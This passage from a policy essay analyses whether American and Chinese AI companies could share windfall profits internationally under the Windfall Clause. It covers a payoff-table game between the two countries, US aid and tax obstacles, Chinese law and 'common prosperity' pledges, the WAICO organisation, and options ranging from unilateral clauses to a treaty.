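| US keeps the money | 60, −40 | 0, 0 |

If China lets its company pay, the United States gains $20 billion by doing the same and $60 billion by keeping its own company's money. If China keeps the money, the United States loses $40 billion by paying and nothing by keeping. So keeping is better for the United States either way, and China is in the same position. Both end up with nothing, although both could have had $20 billion. (The example treats every dollar a company pays as a loss to its country. That overstates the loss, since foreigners own some of the shares.)

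The simplest remedy is to make each payment depend on the other. If neither company owes anything until both governments agree to allow the payments, neither side can end up paying alone, and agreeing is worth $20 billion to each. Making the payments annual also helps. A government that cheated would gain an extra $40 billion in the first year but lose $20 billion in every later year once its rival stopped paying, so the losses would cancel out the gain after about two years.

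A windfall might come to only one of the two countries, in which case a rule that neither pays unless both do would produce no payments. The governments could instead agree on a joint trigger, under which payments start once the combined AI profits of their companies pass a set share of gross world product (GWP), and each company pays according to its own profits. If all the profits were in one country, that country would lose $40 billion a year and the other would gain $60 billion. Before the outcome is known, a government would expect to gain from the deal only if it put its own chance of hosting the winner below 60%, and the American government may well put its chance higher.

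Fear of war, refugees and lost trade could change the result more than any contract. If the two governments thought that $100 billion sent abroad by either would spare each of them $110 billion in such harm, each would want to pay whether or not the other did. If they thought it would spare each of them less than $50 billion, they would lose money even if both paid. Rivalry would make a deal less attractive. If each government counted every dollar its rival gained as a dollar lost, the gains from a mutual deal would cancel out completely.

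*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives several reasons why rivals sometimes cooperate on dangerous technology, including risks that no country can manage alone and the wish to avoid accidental escalation. Its example is the November 2024 agreement between the United States and China to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands. That agreement cost neither country any money, though, and a country that leads in a technology may also share it simply because doing so serves its own interests.

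### What Washington has done about money going abroad

In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid that it had already approved. The Senate voted 51 to 48 and the House 216 to 213, with no Democrat in favour. By then the Trump administration had closed the main aid agency, USAID, and moved its remaining work to the State Department. Congress's budget for 2026 still included around $50 billion for diplomacy and foreign assistance, but the $488 billion a year in the 2020 report's example is several times what the United States has ever spent on aid in a year.

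Payments under the Windfall Clause wouldn't come out of the federal budget, so these votes are only indirect evidence of how Congress would treat them. American law already contains some more direct obstacles. A company can deduct a gift to a charitable trust only if the trust spends the money in the United States. This restriction doesn't apply to charities that are corporations, so a Windfall Trust might be better off as a corporation. Since January 2026 the United States has charged a 1% tax on money that people send abroad in cash. A 1977 law also lets the president declare a national emergency and block transfers to foreigners. It exempts gifts such as food and medicine, but not gifts of money.

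The US government has also tried to stop other countries from collecting the money themselves. Bangladesh normally can't tax Facebook's profits because the company has no office there, even though it has some 65 million users in the country. According to an analysis cited in *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (Saadoun, 2026), six large technology companies earned nearly half their revenue outside the United States between 2015 and 2024 but recorded only 30% of their estimated taxes as owed to foreign governments.

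Some countries have responded with digital services taxes, which they charge on revenue from local users. Canada was about to collect its first payments in June 2025 when President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada dropped it two days later. That August he threatened higher tariffs and restrictions on American chips for any country with such a tax. A country that taxed American AI companies might therefore lose the chips it needs to run any AI model, including the free Chinese ones.

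A distributor connected to the United Nations would probably get little support from Washington either. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, and that same month Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. When the General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI in February, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

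The administration would rather sell AI than share the profits from it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries, partly to keep them from depending on Chinese technology. An executive order on the same day offered federal financing for these exports. But the government can also withdraw access. Chow reported that in June 2026 an emergency export directive forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models worldwide. A foreign hospital that had bought an American package could have lost its best model over a security dispute it had no part in.

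### Should Americans want to share?

The best argument for the United States to let the money go abroad is that it could afford to and might need the goodwill. Under the Clause's illustrative brackets, a company with profits equal to 10% of GWP, or $12.6 trillion at the 2026 level, would owe the distributor about $2.3 trillion. The federal government would still collect about $2.4 trillion in corporate tax, even after the maximum deduction for charitable gifts. The United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would therefore receive slightly more than the rest of the world combined, before counting what American shareholders kept.

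In return, the United States might get other countries' cooperation on AI safety, which matters because a company can train a dangerous model anywhere with enough chips and electricity. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that sharing AI resources might also increase the leading countries' market share. Allies can also bring money and talent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists shared costs as the first advantage of a joint AI project between the United States, its allies and private companies. The disadvantages it lists include having to share access and benefits, having to make decisions jointly, and weaker security.

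The argument about markets is weaker for cash than for technology. A family in Kenya that receives $49 a year will spend it on food or school fees, and very little of that money will reach American companies. Cheap access to American models would do more for American exports, which helps explain why the US government prefers it.

The best argument against sharing is that the US government has a duty to its own citizens that it doesn't have to people in other countries. If AI puts American bookkeepers and drivers out of work, the government will lose the taxes they paid and have to support them. Americans also helped pay for the research behind AI. Critics can add that the money may help bad governments stay in power, and that a company giving away a fifth of its profits might fall behind a Chinese rival that gives away nothing.

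In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh offer five moral arguments on the other side, based on human rights, doing good, the luck of where people are born, shared human knowledge and injustice in the world economy. They accept that the argument from human rights loses its force once people's basic needs are met. An American who was persuaded only by that argument could therefore support a limited fund for the very poorest and reject a dividend for everyone. By the figures used earlier, lifting 800 million people out of extreme poverty would cost at most $300 billion a year, about an eighth of what the distributor would receive in the example above.

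The case against sharing profits abroad weakens as the windfall grows. It is quite strong while a company's profits are near 1% of GWP and the government is struggling to pay for unemployment at home. It is hard to defend at 10%, when the country could afford both to support its unemployed and to share money abroad. But taxpayers will probably be used to having the money by then, which is a reason to settle the matter early.

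### What the midterms change

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Cancelling approved aid takes a majority in both houses, so they will be able to block another cancellation like the one in July 2025. They will find it harder to make the president spend what they approve. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion of aid while a lawsuit over it continued.

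President Trump stays in office until January 2029. He can veto bills, threaten tariffs and declare emergencies, and he would have to sign any agreement with China. The Democrats did not campaign on sharing AI profits with other countries. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, found that candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The new Congress may be more willing to tax AI companies, but Sanders's plan, like Trump's, would spend the money on people in the United States. A heavier national tax could make the companies less willing to send money abroad, so the election may have made sharing within the United States more likely and sharing with other countries less likely.

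### What Chinese law allows

O'Keefe and colleagues devoted only a page to Chinese law and stressed that none of them was an expert in it. They found it friendlier to corporate giving than Delaware's. Since 2006 the Communist Party has had a policy that governments at every level should strengthen companies' social responsibility. The Company Law required companies to observe "social morality and business ethics" and bear social responsibilities, although no court would enforce that article. Some local governments gave generous companies extra points towards an official certificate, and others asked companies to pay for approved projects.

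China's revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, still encourages companies to take part in public welfare. Chinese companies can deduct gifts to approved charities up to 12% of their annual profits, slightly more than the American limit. Chinese contract law may also suit the Clause better than American law in one respect. A donor can usually withdraw a promised gift before handing it over, but if the gift is for a public purpose such as relieving poverty, the donor cannot withdraw it and the recipient can sue for it. The donor can still stop paying if its finances become much worse.

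Chinese company law may matter less than it seems to, because the listed parent companies of Alibaba and Tencent are registered in the Cayman Islands. A Chinese company that signed the Clause through its parent could be bound by Cayman law while a subsidiary in Hangzhou held its profits.

Those profits would then have to leave the country. China limits how much money people and companies can take abroad, and a company that wants to donate foreign currency has to show its bank a notarised agreement with the recipient. Officials can easily approve ordinary gifts, but they would be very unlikely to treat a payment of $488 billion a year as one, since it would equal about 15% of the government's foreign currency reserves. However, a company earning a worldwide windfall would collect much of its money outside China and could pay the distributor from there if the Chinese government allowed it.

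Whether a Chinese company could share its windfall would depend mainly on Beijing's permission. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant from selling shares worth more than $34 billion, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised them. Funds connected to the state have since bought 1% stakes in units of ByteDance and Alibaba, with the right to name a director. A government with this much control could make a signatory pay far more reliably than a Delaware court could. It could also stop the payments suddenly, and the organisation distributing the money would have nowhere to appeal.

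### Is there anything to share?

Chinese developers are further from a windfall than American ones. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) valued China's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025. A single company would need profits of about seven times that amount to reach the windfall threshold. Tencent, one of China's most profitable technology companies, would have needed three or four times its 2024 profits to owe anything.

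Developers that give their models away earn much less. MiniMax lost $465 million in 2024 on revenue of about $31 million, though its revenue has grown quickly since. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects the rising cost of training to tempt Chinese companies to stop publishing their models and charge for them. That would make a Chinese windfall somewhat more likely, but other countries would lose free access to the models.

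### Giving when the party asks

China's government has gotten very large promises from technology companies without a contract. On August 17, 2021, Xi Jinping told a party meeting that China should pursue "common prosperity", partly by encouraging rich people and companies to give more back. The next day Tencent promised 50 billion yuan, in addition to the 50 billion it had promised in April. Two weeks later Alibaba promised 100 billion yuan by 2025. Each company's total was about $15.5 billion.

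At their current profits, the four American companies that would owe the most under the Clause would pay a total of about $12 billion over five years. Two Chinese companies promised more than twice as much within a few months, and no shareholder stopped them. Regulators had fined one of the two, Alibaba, $2.8 billion that April, and the timing makes it hard to believe that the companies were acting freely.

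The pledges have serious weaknesses as a model for sharing across borders. Nearly all the projects were in China, including a 20 billion yuan fund for Alibaba's home province. Some of the money was for technology and small businesses, which could bring Alibaba customers. Nobody outside the companies had a right to any of it, and officials used the slogan much less once the economy slowed. The state could quickly get Chinese companies to make a windfall payment, but the party would choose who received it and could change its mind when it needed the money at home.

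### What Beijing offers other countries

Like the United States, China offers other countries access to AI but not a share of the profits. At a conference in July 2025, it published an action plan that describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and its premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

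Twenty-nine countries signed that organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. A council will make its decisions and a secretariat will carry them out, and its first priority is helping developing countries to use AI, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, counted 37 members by August, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, but not India, Nigeria or any of the G7 countries. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half the world's people. Their share is closer to 40% according to UN figures, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

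China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6 (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026) described China as the first of 38 founding members to ratify it. The organisation was not yet fully running.

Xi (2026), in *Full text*, gave Beijing's reasons at the Shanghai conference in July. He called AI an asset that contains "humanity's collective wisdom", a claim close to Yelizarova's argument for a global dividend. He also wanted to prevent a "new historical injustice". He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses over five years, centres for applying AI with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. If the 130 or so countries in the G77 divided the training places equally, each would get about eight a year.

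The weather system could save many lives for little money, and the free models are worth far more than the training. Still, none of this gives a country a claim on Chinese companies' profits, and the speech didn't mention such a claim.

Critics see China's offer as a plan to make poorer countries depend on its technology. Schaefer calls the popularity of China's open models a rare chance to do that while the United States has no cheap equivalent. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology have had little success, though she finds this offer more attractive than most. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks China's promises will be taken seriously in countries with no leading AI developers, which is most of the world. But she doubts that Beijing would put diversity ahead of its own politics, and can't imagine it supporting Taiwan's effort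 to build a model on Taiwanese data.

Both readings may be right. A cheap Chinese model can help a clinic in Lusaka whatever Beijing's motives, and the United States has similar motives for its own exports. A more practical worry is that the offer may not last. In July, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

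AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the proposed rules would cover installing a model with restricted technology on servers overseas, but not using a Chinese model abroad through a website or app. Models that companies have already published would stay free, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Within days, Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reported that both companies had been cleared to take their models abroad, so officials don't seem eager to stop the trade. But a country becomes independent of the developer by running a model on its own computers, and Beijing chose to control that rather than use through a website or app, which it can cut off.

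### Who could block a clause

American companies could sign a windfall clause alone, companies in both countries could sign separate clauses, or the two governments could agree on a treaty that covers both countries.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Only American companies sign | American signatories | The companies, the president, Congress |
| Separate clauses | Signatories in each country | All of these, plus the Chinese government |
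| A treaty | Every company above the threshold | The president, 34 senators, the Chinese government |

#### Only American companies sign

American companies could sign alone without anyone's permission, so this arrangement is the easiest to start. But it puts the United States in the worst position in the payoff table. Congress could tax the payments, and the president could use emergency powers to block them.

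Opponents could easily attack the Clause for sending American money to China. If a global trust paid everyone equally from the $488 billion, the more than one billion people likely to live in China in 2060 would receive over $50 billion a year from American companies, while Chinese companies paid nothing. The distributor could exclude people in any country whose AI companies hadn't signed. That would punish people for a decision they had no part in, but it would probably make the Clause much easier to defend in Congress. The Chinese government might also refuse to let a foreign trust pay its citizens, but it can't stop American companies from paying people in other countries.

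#### Separate clauses

Separate clauses for American and Chinese companies would at least formally address the complaint that China pays nothing. Each country's companies could sign a contract with their own distributor under their own law, without either government having to sign anything. Each clause could suspend payments if the other country blocked payments from its companies.

The same formula could still produce very different payments. An American company with profits of 2% of GWP would owe 0.209% of GWP, while a Chinese company with profits of 0.5% would owe 0.004%, about one-fiftieth as much. American politicians might call that unfair even though both companies had kept the same promise. If they insisted that the American company pay no more than the Chinese one, the poorest countries would lose nearly all the money.

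Each side would also need to trust the other's accounts. Alibaba and Tencent publish theirs, but privately owned developers such as DeepSeek and ByteDance don't have to. The Chinese distributor would almost certainly answer to the Communist Party and might favour members of WAICO. An American one might come under pressure to favour countries that buy American technology. A country like Kenya, which belongs to WAICO and does a lot of business with American companies, could benefit from this competition, but others might have to choose between the two sides.

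#### A treaty

A treaty could deal with the incentive to wait by making each country's payments depend on the other's and by covering companies that would never have signed. It could also settle how each government taxes the payments, and bring in countries such as India or the Gulf states before they have large AI companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposed body that would certify whether countries comply with safety standards and require certified countries to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both joined something similar for sharing profits, few other countries could accept the trade restrictions that would come with staying outside.

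China could approve a treaty quickly if its leaders wanted one. Its legislature ratified the WAICO agreement in less than four months. In the United States a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators can block it, and the Law of the Sea convention has never received that approval. Congress could instead approve the agreement as an ordinary law, with a majority in each house and the president's signature. Either way, a later president could try to withdraw, as Trump has from dozens of organisations.

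After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, in which the White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found no major breakthroughs at the summit. The statements are vague about what "benefits" means, and neither government has proposed to discuss profits.

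The two governments might start with a much smaller promise, which is not to block or specially tax payments their companies have already agreed to make. Each government would keep its ordinary taxes, and neither would have to persuade a company to sign. The promise could lapse if either side broke it. An American president might be able to include it in a trade deal without Senate approval, although the next president could drop it just as easily.
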